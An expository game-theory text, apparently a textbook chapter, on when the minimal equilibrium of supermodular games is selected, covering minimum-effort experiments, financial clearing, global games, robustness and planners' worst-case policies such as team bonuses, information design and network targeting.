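Each subject earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1, but a subject who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only $0.10. The game is supermodular because extra effort is worth more when the others' lowest effort is higher. Every profile in which all subjects choose the same effort is an equilibrium. Everyone chooses 1 in the minimal equilibrium and 7 in the greatest, so the bounds from reasoning and learning do not exclude any effort level.

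Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates played repeatedly, without communicating, and learned the lowest effort after each round. Some groups then played with free effort, with costly effort again and finally in pairs. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, reports what happened:

| Treatment, in order of play | Cost per unit of effort | Result |
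|---|---|---|
| Large group | $0.10 | Efforts varied widely at first; 72% of subjects reached 1 within ten rounds |
| Large group | None | 84% chose 7 in the first round, and 96% had reached it by the fifth |
| Large group again | $0.10 | Efforts varied widely at first; 84% reached 1 within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached 7 within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

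The subjects understood the game, as the treatment with free effort shows. Uncertainty about the others stopped them from choosing 7 when effort was costly. Consider a subject who is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of these too. Choosing 7 costs $0.60 more and brings in $1.20 more only if everybody else also chooses 7, so it is worthwhile if the probability of that is above one half. In a pair, the partner must therefore choose 7 with a probability of more than 50 per cent, while in a group of 15 whose members decide independently, each of the other 14 must do so with a probability of more than 95 per cent.

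Best responses to the previous round do not fully explain the fall in effort. If all subjects had best-responded to the previous round, a large group would have settled at its lowest first-round effort. If that effort was above 1, the group could reach 1 only if someone chose an effort below the previous minimum. This makes sense for a subject who suspects that others are about to do the same.

The two pair treatments differed only in whether subjects kept the same partner. In a fixed pair, a subject who chooses a high effort can hope that the partner will raise their effort too and that the subject will benefit later, whereas with changing partners that benefit goes to someone else. Crawford considers fixed pairs the only treatment in which subjects seem to have tried to influence each other's future choices.

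He also describes a companion experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which payoffs depended on the median effort of a group, usually of nine people. A higher median paid more, and subjects lost money in proportion to the square of their distance from it. Again, every common effort from 1 to 7 was an equilibrium. Because a subject can shift the median, these payoffs satisfy neither increasing differences nor single crossing. Best responses still rise with the others' efforts, because in a group of nine a subject's best response is the fifth-lowest of the other eight efforts. With three minor exceptions, groups converged completely to their own first-round median within five or ten rounds. *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models* describes a later version with seven subjects and efforts from 1 to 14, again as a case in which history selects the equilibrium.

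Large groups' choices fell to the lowest level in the minimum game but stayed near where they started in the median game. The simplest explanation is that one cautious player can sharply lower a group's minimum but barely changes its median. Crawford reports that Mark Isaac and colleagues found similar results in games like the large-group minimum game.

### Getting groups off the lowest effort

The calculation above also shows why the cost of effort should matter, even though the equilibria are the same at any positive cost below $0.20 per unit. If effort cost $0.02 per unit instead of $0.10, choosing 7 over 1 would be worthwhile if the chance that everybody else chooses 7 exceeded 10 per cent. In the group of 15, each of the others would then need to choose 7 with a probability of 85 per cent instead of 95. Goeree and Holt varied the cost of effort in minimum- and median-effort games with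 two and three players, and found that effort fell as the cost rose.

A larger reward for coordination can raise effort in a group that has already settled on a low level. In *A Change Would Do You Good* (2006), Jordi Brandts and David Cooper first let groups play with low rewards until most had settled on low effort. They then raised the bonus that depended on the group's lowest effort. Effort rose, and large increases in the bonus worked no better than small ones. When they cut the bonus again, groups that had reached high effort mostly stayed there.

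This lasting effect contrasts with the large groups of Van Huyck and colleagues, which fell back to 1 as soon as effort became costly again. Group size may be part of the reason, since Brandts and Cooper used groups of four. The experiments also differed in what subjects could learn from the high-effort rounds. Choosing 7 involves no risk when effort is free, so a history of sevens gives little evidence about who would choose 7 at a cost. If effort stays costly and only the bonus changes, subjects who see high effort have evidence that the others are willing to take the risk.

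Letting players choose their partners may be the most effective way to avoid the minimal equilibrium. In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games* (2016), Arno Riedl, Ingrid Rohde and Martin Strobel let subjects choose whom they interacted with. Subjects who chose high efforts excluded those who chose low ones, and the excluded subjects then raised their efforts. Both small and large groups reached the highest equilibrium.

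The lowest equilibrium is therefore a good prediction for large, fixed groups in which effort is costly and one low choice hurts everyone. It is a poor prediction for pairs that stay together, for groups whose payoffs depend on the median, and for people who can leave a partner who does too little. All these settings have complementarities and several equilibria, so those features alone don't imply that play will end at the lowest one. Outside the laboratory, the starting point may determine which equilibrium players reach. A new technical standard starts with no adopters, and firms that respond only to the adoption they can already see will stop at the minimal equilibrium.

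## When is there good reason to select the minimal equilibrium?

Selecting the minimal equilibrium is reasonable if players start from inaction and join only when joining raises their payoff. It is also reasonable if an analyst wants the worst case in a game with positive spillovers. Other theories of equilibrium selection predict the minimal equilibrium for some payoffs but not for others.

The minimal equilibrium is quick to compute when each choice has few levels, but this is no evidence that anyone plays it. Iterating down from the highest levels finds the greatest equilibrium just as quickly.

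The order on strategies doesn't give a reason to select the minimal equilibrium either, because reversing every player's order makes that equilibrium the greatest without changing anyone's payoffs. A reason for selecting one equilibrium must therefore come from facts about the players, such as which strategies they start from, what they know and whether they can talk to each other.

### Starting from inaction

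A new technical standard is the typical case where there is good reason to select the minimal equilibrium, because adoption starts at zero and rises to that equilibrium if firms respond only to the adoption they can see. A few early adopters don't change this if they would adopt in the minimal equilibrium anyway, but a joint pilot by firms 4 and 5 could lead all five firms to adopt.

The same argument favours the greatest equilibrium when all firms already use a standard and each considers leaving.

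The argument also assumes that firms don't look ahead. Suppose the five firms are at 11100 and choose again every month. If firm 4 adopts now, it loses ½ this month. Firm 5 then sees four adopters and joins next month, after which firm 4 earns ½ a month. After three months firm 4 is ahead by ½, so it has a reason to adopt if it looks even that far ahead. But firm 5 could make the same calculation, and each would rather let the other take the first month's loss. The case for the minimal equilibrium is stronger when there are many small players, because one player's move then has little effect on the others.

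### Paying debts from nothing

In some settings, the adjustment process guarantees the lowest outcome. Csóka and Herings (2018), in *Decentralized Clearing in Financial Networks*, study agents who owe each other money and may be unable to pay in full. What each agent can pay depends on what it receives. Payments clear the network if they follow the bankruptcy rules, no agent pays more than it has, and no agent with unpaid debts could afford the next larger payment the rules allow.

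Agents here follow rules instead of maximising payoffs, but the same mathematics applies. An agent that receives more pays at least as much as before, so the map from payments received to payments made is monotone. Tarski's theorem therefore implies that least and greatest clearing payments exist.

In one example, three agents each have 1 unit of money. Agents 1 and 2 each owe 2 units to the other and 2 units to agent 3, who owes nothing. Payments must be in whole units, and creditors with equal claims must receive equal amounts.

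| Clearing payments | Agent 1 ends with | Agent 2 ends with | Agent 3 ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least: nobody pays | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Greatest: agents 1 and 2 pay each creditor 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

To pay both creditors equally, agent 1 needs 2 units and has only 1. It could pay if agent 2 paid first, but agent 2 has the same problem, so neither can start without a central authority. An authority that maximises total payments can make both pay at once, which gives the greatest solution.

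Csóka and Herings prove that every decentralised process in a large class ends at the least clearing payments. The process starts with no payments. At each step, some agent that can afford a further payment makes one, and the process stops when no agent can. The order of agents and the sizes of their payments can be arbitrary, even random. The proof resembles the one for iteration from the bottom. If current payments are at or below the least clearing payments, an agent has no more money than it would have under the least clearing payments, so its next payment can't take it above its least clearing payment. Each further payment is at least one unit, so the process ends, and it can end only at clearing payments.

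This is a good reason to select the least solution, because agents can't pay with money that has not arrived. But the choice often matters little. For each agent, let κ be the largest gap between consecutive total payments that the rules allow it to make. Moving from the least to the greatest solution costs an agent at most κ − 1 and gains it at most the sum of κ − 1 over the other agents. The example reaches both limits. With 100 agents, payments in cents and the same proportional rule, κ is at most 99, so an agent can lose at most 98 cents and gain at most $97.02. The difference can be large if agents must pay all their debts or none.

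The result also requires a smallest unit of money. Suppose agent 3 owes 2 units to agent 1 and money is perfectly divisible. An official who always calls on the lowest-numbered agent able to pay would alternate between agents 1 and 2 forever, with ever smaller payments, and never reach agent 3. Payments would then converge to amounts that don't clear the network.

### Who prefers which equilibrium?

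With positive spillovers, the minimal equilibrium is the worst equilibrium for every player. This follows from a welfare theorem of Milgrom and Roberts, which assumes positive spillovers only at each player's lowest strategy. Let y and z be equilibria with y ≥ z, and let lᵢ be player i's lowest strategy. If uᵢ(lᵢ, x₋ᵢ) never falls when the others' strategies rise, then uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(z).

To prove it, write the payoff from any strategy xᵢ as

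uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(lᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + [uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(lᵢ, x₋ᵢ)].

When the others' strategies rise, uᵢ(lᵢ, x₋ᵢ) doesn't fall, by assumption, and the bracket doesn't fall, by increasing differences. So player i has positive spillovers at every strategy, and

uᵢ(yᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, y₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ).

The first inequality holds because yᵢ is a best response to y₋ᵢ, and the second because y₋ᵢ ≥ z₋ᵢ.

The condition holds in the five-firm game, where a firm that stays out gets 0 whatever the others do. All five firms are indeed better off at 11111 than at 11100.

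Even the greatest equilibrium is not always the best outcome available. In the earlier price game, both firms charge 10/3 in the only equilibrium and earn about 22.2 each. If both charged 5, they would earn 25 each, but each would then want to undercut the other.

If each player's payoff falls when the others choose higher strategies, the ranking reverses. A depositor is worse off when others withdraw, so if withdrawing is the higher strategy, depositors like the minimal equilibrium best.

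If spillovers are positive for some players and negative for others, the greatest equilibrium is best for the first group and worst for the second, and the minimal equilibrium is the reverse. In the Cournot duopoly with firm 2's order reversed, firm 1 produces least in the minimal equilibrium and earns its lowest equilibrium profit, while firm 2 earns its highest. Milgrom and Roberts also mention technology adoption, where the equilibrium with the most adoption is best for users the old technology served badly and worst for those it served well.

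The theorem justifies using the minimal equilibrium as a worst case when spillovers are positive, because every player then gets at least as much in any other equilibrium. The analyst can use it this way without believing that anyone will play it, and the policy designs in the next section are based on this worst case. In the bank run, however, the worst case is the greatest equilibrium. When spillovers differ in sign, there may be no equilibrium that is worst for everyone.

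### Would talking help?

Players who can talk to each other have a reason to avoid an equilibrium that is worst for all of them. Firms 4 and 5, for example, could agree to adopt together. Neither gains by making a false promise, because a firm that stays out gets 0 whether or not the other adopts.

Talk is less reliable when a player benefits from the others' high strategies even while choosing a low one. Morris and Shin (2000) illustrate this in *Global Games* with an argument from Baliga and Morris. Two players decide whether to invest, and each has private information about how profitable investment is. Each also receives an extra δ if the other invests, whether or not they invest themselves. If δ is zero or negative, they can truthfully share their information and invest whenever it is efficient. If δ is positive, each wants to persuade the other to invest even when not planning to invest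 themselves, so full honesty is no longer an equilibrium, though some talk may still help. The positive spillovers that make the minimal equilibrium undesirable can therefore make it harder to escape by talking.

### When players are slightly unsure of the payoffs

In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced these games in 1993 and showed that such errors can leave only one equilibrium.

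Suppose many small players decide whether to invest. Investing pays the share of the others who invest minus a cost c, and not investing pays 0. If everyone knows c and it lies between 0 and 1, everyone investing and no one investing are both equilibria. Now suppose that c is drawn uniformly from a wide range extending below 0 and above 1, and that each player sees c plus a small independent error.

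A player whose estimate of c is below 0 invests whatever the others do. A player with an estimate just above 0 expects almost half of the others to have estimates below 0 and invest, so this player invests too. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, this step extends investment to estimates of up to about 0.027, and the next step to about 0.05. Further steps raise the cutoff below which players invest towards ½. Similarly, players with estimates above 1 never invest, so players with estimates just below 1 don't either, and the cutoff above which players don't invest falls towards ½.

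The cutoffs meet at ½ because a player can't tell from their own estimate how it ranks among everyone's. Suppose all players invest when their estimates are below k. A player whose estimate is exactly k thinks the share of others who invest is equally likely to be anything from none to all. The expected share is ½, so the expected gain from investing is ½ − k. This player is indifferent only if k = ½.

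As the errors shrink, almost everyone therefore invests if c is below ½, and almost nobody does if c is above ½. Small private errors select the minimal equilibrium, in which nobody invests, only when c exceeds ½. That equilibrium is inefficient when c is between ½ and 1, because everyone would get a positive payoff of 1 − c if everyone invested.

Reaching the cutoff by deletion takes many rounds when the errors are small, and few people would reason that far. Morris and Shin point out that a player makes the same choice by a much simpler procedure, which is to estimate c, treat every share of investors as equally likely, and pick the better action. This procedure extends to any game with complementarities in which identical players choose between two actions. It selects the minimal equilibrium when the gain from the higher action, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, is negative.

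The errors must be private, because if everyone saw the same imperfect estimate of c, both equilibria would exist again whenever that estimate was between 0 and 1.

In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extend the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions. The selected equilibrium may then depend on the details of the errors, although they give conditions on payoffs under which it doesn't. With identical players and two actions, the distribution of the errors doesn't affect which equilibrium is selected.

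### Robustness to any small doubt

Robustness to incomplete information is a more demanding test than a global game, because it considers every kind of uncertainty about payoffs rather than one particular kind. A profile is robust if every incomplete-information game in which players very probably have the original payoffs, and know that they do, has an equilibrium in which they very probably play that profile.

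Let f_i(S) be player i's gain from choosing 1 instead of 0 when the players in S choose 1. The profile in which everyone chooses 0 is a strict monotone potential maximiser if there are a function v and positive weights λᵢ such that

λᵢ f_i(S) ≤ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

for every player i and every set S of other players, and v is higher for the empty set than for any other set. Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Generalized Belief Operator and Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, prove that in generic games of this kind, meaning all but exceptional cases, a profile is robust if and only if it is a monotone potential maximiser. Oyama and Takahashi (2024) remove the exceptions for the lowest and highest profiles, and show that the equivalence can fail for profiles in between.

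To see why the condition works, suppose a few players have unusual payoffs that make them always choose 1, and others follow. An ordinary player follows only if they expect to gain, so v must rise on average as ordinary players join. But if only ordinary players join, v ends lower than it started. Cases that include an unusual player can offset this loss, but they are rare, so the choice of 1 can spread only a little.

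For the investment game with n players, take

v(S) = m(m − 1)/(2(n − 1)) − cm,

where m is the number of players in S. When a player joins m others, v rises by m/(n − 1) − c, which is exactly that player's gain. The value is 0 when nobody invests and n(½ − c) when everybody does, and it is never higher in between. No investment is therefore robust when c is above ½, as in the global game.

*Robustness in Binary-Action Supermodular Games* (Oyama, 2023) shows how a tiny doubt can make everyone invest when c is below ½. The players are put in a random order, and each is told only the sum of their position and a random whole number, which is the same for everyone and usually very large. Players whose sum is below n always invest, but such sums are very rare. Now consider a player with a higher sum, and suppose that everyone with a lower sum than theirs invests. This player can barely tell their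 position, so they expect about half of the others to be ahead of them and to invest. Their expected gain from investing is at least about ½ − c, so they invest too. By induction, everyone always invests.

In the five-firm game, the potential is m(m − 1)/2 minus the sum of kᵢ − ½ over the m adopters, which is 1½ at both the minimal equilibrium, 11100, and the greatest, 11111. If firms 4 and 5 had thresholds of 4.1 instead of 4, both profiles would still be equilibria, but the potential would be highest at 11100. With thresholds of 3.9, it would be highest at 11111. In a game with an exact potential like this one, an equilibrium is robust if it is the only maximiser of the potential, so a small change in two thresholds switches the selection from the minimal equilibrium to the greatest.

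*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) extends the theory to games in which players already have private information. It shows that if a supermodular game has a potential and only one equilibrium maximises the potential's expected value, that equilibrium is robust. This result doesn't require any player to have a dominant action, whereas the global-game argument does. It is still unknown whether a monotone potential is also necessary for robustness in these games.

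### Rare mistakes over a very long time

*Equilibrium selection in supermodular games with mean payoff technologies* (Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe, 2004) uses an evolutionary model, in which players revise their strategies repeatedly. They usually best-respond to what the others are doing, but occasionally choose a strategy at random. As these mistakes become rarer, players spend almost all their time at the equilibria that are hardest to leave. If a game has two equilibria, the one that takes more simultaneous mistakes to leave is selected.

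This rule can give a different answer from global games and potentials. In each of three example games, ten players decide whether to invest at cost c, and for every c between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium where no one invests and another where everyone does. The table shows when each rule selects the minimal equilibrium.

| Return on investing | Global games and potentials | Rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|
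| 1 if at least one other player invests | c above 0.9 | Never |
| The share of the others who invest | c above 0.5 | c above 5/9, with a tie between 4/9 and 5/9 |
| 1 if all nine others invest | c above 0.1 | Always |

The figures for global games and potentials assume that every number of other investors from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The probability that all nine others invest is then 0.1, so when investing requires all nine, it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.1. With rare mistakes by players, the cost hardly matters in the first and last games. In the game that requires all nine others, one player's mistake is enough to make the rest stop, while starting investment again takes nine mistakes.

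Players who start from inaction reach the minimal equilibrium in all three games, whatever the cost. If they could make a binding agreement, they would choose the greatest equilibrium.

The last game resembles the minimum-effort experiment, which would correspond to c = ½ if subjects could choose only efforts 1 and 7. With n players, potentials select the low effort when c exceeds 1/n. At c = ½, they therefore select it for groups of three or more and give a tie for pairs. This fits the fall to the lowest effort in large groups, but it doesn't explain why fixed pairs and random pairs behaved differently.

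With more than two strategies, long-run selection can avoid both extremes. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe describe a result by Jack Robles for games in which players try to match the average strategy. The selected equilibria stay away from the lowest and highest strategies and always include the efficient equilibrium. Hansen and Kaarbøe later found that selection in these games depends on how players round the average to an available strategy, and that a suitable rounding rule can lead to the selection of any candidate equilibrium. Hehenkamp and Kaarbøe give conditions under which rounding does not affect selection once the grid of strategies is fine enough. Among other things, the underlying game must have a continuous best-response function and finitely many equilibria.

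Long-run selection may also take too long to matter. Suppose 100 players play the game in which the return on investing is the share of the others who invest, with c = 0.6. It takes 40 simultaneous mistakes to leave the equilibrium where everyone invests and 60 to leave the one where no one does, so the minimal equilibrium is selected in the long run. But if each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds and otherwise best-responds to the previous round, a group that starts with everyone investing will take about 10⁵² rounds on average to leave that equilibrium.

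## What can a planner guarantee if the minimal equilibrium is played?

A planner who wants players to choose high strategies can count only on what they do in the minimal equilibrium. If the planner's payoff never falls when strategies rise, the minimal equilibrium is the worst one for the planner under any given policy. A cautious planner therefore picks the policy whose minimal equilibrium gives the highest payoff.

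In the five-firm example, full adoption is already an equilibrium, so an optimistic planner would do nothing. A cautious planner has to raise the minimal equilibrium, 11100, in which only firms 1 to 3 adopt. A subsidy of just over ½ is enough to make firm 4 adopt, and firm 5 then follows. Whether the subsidy is worth paying depends on the reasons given above for expecting the minimal equilibrium.

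### Bonuses for a team

In *Incentives and Discrimination*, slides on his 2004 article of the same name, Winter (2024) studies how to pay a team whose members might all shirk. Suppose two workers each handle one task. Working costs a worker 1 and makes the task succeed for certain, while a shirker's task succeeds with probability ½. The project succeeds only if both tasks do, so its probability of success is ¼ if nobody works, ½ if one worker does and 1 if both do. The firm sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays worker i a bonus vᵢ if so.

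Working raises the probability of success by ¼ if the other worker shirks and by ½ if the other works. Worker i therefore gains vᵢ/4 − 1 from working if the other shirks and vᵢ/2 − 1 if the other works. With bonuses of 2 each, both working is an equilibrium. But a worker who works alone loses ½, so both shirking is an equilibrium too.

To rule out shirking, the firm must make at least one worker willing to work alone, which takes a bonus above 4. The other worker can then rely on the first and needs only a little over 2. The guarantee costs just over 6 in total instead of 4, and the two identical workers get different pay. Equal bonuses would have to exceed 4 each.

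Iteration from the bottom goes from 00 to 10 to 11, and each bonus is just large enough to make the next worker start working, given who is already working. With more workers, the firm pays one enough to work alone, a second enough to work if the first does, and so on. Three workers with these tasks need bonuses just above 8, 4 and 2.

Tiny differences between workers can decide who gets which bonus. In Winter's example, three workers have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. These bonuses are eight, four and two times the workers' costs, and the total is lowest when the worker with the lowest cost gets the largest multiple. Winter proves that the cheapest scheme that guarantees effort gives every worker a different bonus exactly when each additional worker raises the probability of success by more than the one before.

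The guarantee is cheaper if the workers can coordinate. With bonuses of 2, each worker gets 1 if both work and ½ if both shirk, so two workers who can agree on a joint plan will not stay at the shirking equilibrium. Winter shows that equal bonuses are enough in this case.

The firm also pays less if the second worker sees what the first has done. With a bonus just above 2, the second worker works only if the first has worked. The first worker therefore raises the probability of success from ¼ to 1 by working, and needs a bonus just over 4/3. The total, just over 3⅓, is less than the firm would pay two workers who choose simultaneously, even if it could rely on them to coordinate.

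When workers choose simultaneously, the firm can save money by hiding the order from them. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, credits this result to Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport. Suppose each worker thinks they are equally likely to be first or second, and expects the other to work only if the other is first. The average gain from working is

½(v/4 − 1) + ½(v/2 − 1) = 3v/8 − 1,

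which is positive if v exceeds 8/3. Equal bonuses just above 8/3 cost about 5.33 in total, compared with 6 when the order is public. The firm must also, with a very small probability, secretly offer a worker a bonus large enough to make working worthwhile in any case. This gives the order a starting point, and the workers must be unable to tell how far they are from it.

Equal pay can also return when payoffs are uncertain. In *Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023), an uncertain factor affects what workers gain from effort, and the bonuses that guarantee effort are the same for identical workers.

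The problem is much easier if the firm can observe effort directly, because it can then pay each worker just over 1 for working, and shirking is never a best response. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* attributes unequal pay to the assumption that the principal sees only the joint result or each agent's own action. A principal who can tie one agent's reward to the others' actions can make the desired action dominant while treating identical agents the same.

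A firm that wants to guarantee effort may also need to organise its monitoring differently. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) compares the cheapest contract that guarantees effort with the cheapest one that relies on coordination. The two contracts use different monitoring structures, and under the second, it is still an equilibrium for everyone to shirk.

### Choosing what players know

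A planner who cannot change payoffs may still be able to decide what players know about them. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study a planner who sees the state and commits in advance to an information policy, which specifies what each player will learn in each state. Players then choose 0 or 1. An outcome is a joint probability distribution over states and actions, and it is smallest-equilibrium implementable if some information policy produces it in the minimal equilibrium.

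In their main example, two players decide whether to invest. Investing costs 7 for player 1 and 8 for player 2. It returns 3 if the other player also invests and another 9 if the state is good, which happens half the time. The designer wants as many players as possible to invest.

An optimistic designer would advise player 1 to always invest, and player 2 to invest whenever the state is good and with probability 4/5 when it is bad. If player 1 follows this advice, player 2 is only just willing to follow it too, and the expected number of investors is 1.9. But if neither player expects the other to invest, neither will invest.

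Suppose instead that the designer advises both players to invest whenever the state is good and in half the cases when it is bad. Players who receive this advice think that the state is good with probability ⅔. On average, player 1 then gains −1 from investing alone and 2 from investing with the other player, while player 2 gains −2 and 1. A public announcement would still leave an equilibrium in which nobody invests. To remove it, the designer uses a hidden order, as the firm did with its workers. Player 1 comes first with probability ⅔ and player 2 with probability ⅓. If each player expects only someone ahead of them to invest, their average gains are

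player 1: ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0,
player 2: ⅓ × (−2) + ⅔ × 1 = 0.

Giving this advice slightly less often in the bad state makes both gains positive.

| Information policy | Investors if both follow the advice | Investors in the minimal equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic advice | 1.9 | 0 |
| Joint advice, announced publicly | 1.5 | 0 |
| Joint advice, slightly rarer in the bad state, with a hidden order | Just under 1.5 | Just under 1.5 |

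The general condition is called sequential obedience. An outcome satisfies it if the designer can put the players who act into an order, possibly at random and depending on the state, such that every player who ever acts has

Σ ν(γ, θ) dᵢ(γ, θ) > 0.

Here ν(γ, θ) is the probability of state θ and order γ, and dᵢ(γ, θ) is player i's gain from acting in state θ when only the players ahead of i act. The sum runs over all states and all orders that include i. Ordinary obedience is weaker for players who act, because each of them can assume that everyone else will follow the advice.

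Morris and colleagues prove that every smallest-equilibrium implementable outcome satisfies both conditions. To see why sequential obedience is necessary, start with everyone playing 0 and let players update one at a time. Whenever a player with particular information switches to 1, they strictly gain, given who has already switched. Averaging these gains over all the information the player might have gives the inequality above.

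The converse holds if acting is dominant for everyone in some state, and everyone acts in that state with positive probability. The designer can then use the signals from the earlier robustness argument, in which each player hears only the sum of their position in the order and a random whole number. In the investment example, the designer also occasionally tells both players the number 1 when the state is good. A player who hears 1 is almost sure that the state is good, and invests whatever the other player does. By the calculation above, players who hear 2, 3 and so on invest too.

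In a game with a potential, the best guaranteed outcome often has everyone doing the same thing. Morris and colleagues prove that it does when the potential and the designer's objective are both convex, a condition that limits how much the players can differ. The designer then asks everyone to act in as many states as possible while keeping the average potential of joint action non-negative. In the example, the potential when both invest is 6 in the good state and −12 in the bad one, so the designer can ask both to invest in at most half of the bad cases.

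*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (Farhadi and Chli, 2026) turns this into a quick procedure under the convexity assumptions. The designer divides each state's potential by its welfare, both under full participation, sorts the states by this ratio, and includes them from the highest down until the average potential reaches zero. The running time doesn't depend on the number of players. Without convexity, the designer can solve a linear program with one variable for each combination of state and order. Ten players have 9,864,101 possible orders, counting those that leave some players out, so 100 states would require almost a billion variables.

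In their vaccination example, three people decide whether to be vaccinated, and the benefit is high or low with equal probability. Always recommending vaccination would give welfare of 9 if everyone complied, but in the minimal equilibrium nobody complies and welfare is 0. The robust policy always recommends vaccination when the benefit is high and does so about 68 per cent of the time when the benefit is low, which guarantees welfare of almost 8.05.

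Farhadi and Chli's second example shows why the state with a dominant action matters. Ten players decide whether to adopt a technology at a cost of 2, and the private benefit ranges from 0.5 to 2 depending on the state. They calculate that their policy achieves full adoption in the better states. But no player strictly gains by adopting alone in any state, so it is an equilibrium for nobody to adopt, whatever the designer reveals, and the policy cannot guarantee any adoption.

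### Releasing information over time

A designer who can keep releasing information may be able to guarantee the greatest equilibrium. Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2023) prove this in *Informational Puts* for a model in which a large population plays continuously, but each player can change action only at random moments. Everyone sees how many players are choosing the high action, and all information is public.

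The designer says nothing while enough players choose the high action. If too few do, the designer releases a signal that will probably make players slightly more confident but has a small chance of making them noticeably less confident. It could, for example, raise the probability of a good state from 50 to 51 per cent ten times out of eleven, and lower it to 40 per cent otherwise. The average stays at 50 per cent, as it must when players update their beliefs correctly.

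Suppose the high action is dominant once players put the probability that the state is good at 90 per cent or more. At 89 per cent, a player knows that even if others abandoned the high action, the next signal would probably raise beliefs to 90 per cent and later players would return to it. Since players keep their current action for a while, the player chooses the high action now. The same reasoning then applies at 88 per cent and at successively lower beliefs, until the high action would not be worthwhile even if everyone chose it.

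On the equilibrium path nobody abandons the high action, so the designer never has to send the signal. (With finitely many players, the designer sends it with a small probability.) Koh and colleagues also show that the designer has essentially no incentive to break the promise when the signal is due. They contrast their policy with the early warnings that Basak and Zhou study, where players who join an attack cannot withdraw and the designer wants only to avert a disaster.

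### Choosing whom to bring in first

A planner can also bring some players in directly, for instance by giving them a product for free. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2020), in *Optimal Targeting in Super-Modular Games*, look for the smallest set of players who, when fixed at the high action, lead everyone else to choose it too through best responses. In the five-firm example, fixing firm 4 or firm 5 is enough. Fixing firms 1, 2 and 3 achieves nothing, because they adopt anyway.

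To check whether a given set of players works, the planner fixes those players at 1, starts the others at 0 and lets them join one at a time, in any order. This takes a single run, which needs at most (n − s)(n − s + 1)/2 best responses with n players and s of them fixed. For 70 players and 20 fixed, that is 1,275.

Finding the best set is much harder, because there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ways to choose 20 players out of 70. Adding the most effective player at each step may not help. If ten players each need at least five others, fixing up to four of them brings in nobody, and fixing a fifth brings in everyone. In a network, where it matters which players the planner fixes, the planner would therefore have no basis for making the early choices. David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos showed that step-by-step selection works well for a related problem, in which the planner maximises the expected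 spread from a given number of players. Their result relies on random thresholds, which smooth out such jumps.

Como and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of size s exists is NP-complete, by translating 3SAT formulas into networks. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. In the network, a player joins when at least half of its neighbours have joined. Each variable has two players, one for "true" and one for "false", and s is just large enough for the planner to fix one player from each pair plus one extra player. Each clause also has a player, whose four neighbours are the extra player and the three players whose values would satisfy the clause, so it joins if the planner has fixed the extra player and at least one of those three. The whole network joins only if the planner's choices make the formula true.

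The problem is easy when every player responds to the total number of others who act. For participation to grow beyond m players, at least m + 1 players must be willing to act when m others do. The number of players to fix is the largest shortfall,

max over m of (m + 1 − number of players who need at most m others),

where m runs from 0 to n − 1. In the five-firm example, the largest shortfall is at m = 3, where four willing firms are necessary and there are only three, so the planner must fix one firm. The planner should pick the players with the highest thresholds, since the others are easier to bring in later. (Como and colleagues state the formula in shares of players instead of numbers. Because of a rounding slip in the proof, their version can be too high by one, and it gives 2 here.)

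For general networks, they propose a random search that starts with everyone in the fixed set. At each step, it picks a player at random and checks whether this player would choose 1 if only the fixed players did. If so, the search removes the player if they are in the set, and puts them back with a small probability ε if they are not. The set remains sufficient because any player the search removes would choose 1 without being fixed.

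Putting players back prevents the search from getting stuck. Consider four players in a ring, each willing to join when at least one neighbour has. Fixing players 1 and 3 is sufficient, and the search can remove neither, because each has two neighbours outside the set. But fixing player 1 alone would be enough. If the search puts player 2 back, it can then remove 3 and 2 in turn. In the long run, the probability of visiting a particular sufficient set of size k is proportional to εᵏ, so for small ε the search spends most of its time at the smallest sets. Reaching them may take very long, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

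In simulations on random networks of up to 70 players, the search compared well with the exact optimum on networks small enough to calculate it. In the larger networks, only about 30 per cent of players took the high action when the same number of players were fixed but were chosen for having the most links.

Como and colleagues assume that indifferent players are willing to join, which can greatly reduce how many players the planner must fix. In a ring of 100 players who each want to do what most of their neighbours do, fixing one player is then enough to get everyone to join. If indifferent players stay out, as they do in the minimal equilibrium, two neighbours who are both unfixed will never join, so the planner must fix every second player, 50 in total.

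Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, studies a planner who chooses which members of a network to treat, for example by telling them about a loan scheme. Everyone then decides whether to take part, based on their own treatment and on what they expect their neighbours to do. Wang aims to choose the treatments that give the highest welfare in the least favourable equilibrium. The method treats one person at a time, always the one who adds most to this worst-case welfare, and Wang derives a bound on how much welfare this can lose compared with the best choice of treatments.

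Wang applied the method to data on microfinance in 43 Indian villages and found complementarities between households' decisions in 16 of them. In those villages, estimated welfare under Wang's allocation was 20 to 270 per cent higher than under the allocation a local NGO had used, and 116 per cent higher on average. Even the worst equilibrium under Wang's allocation gave higher welfare than the best equilibrium under the NGO's. These figures come from the estimated model, since nobody has tried the new allocation in the villages.

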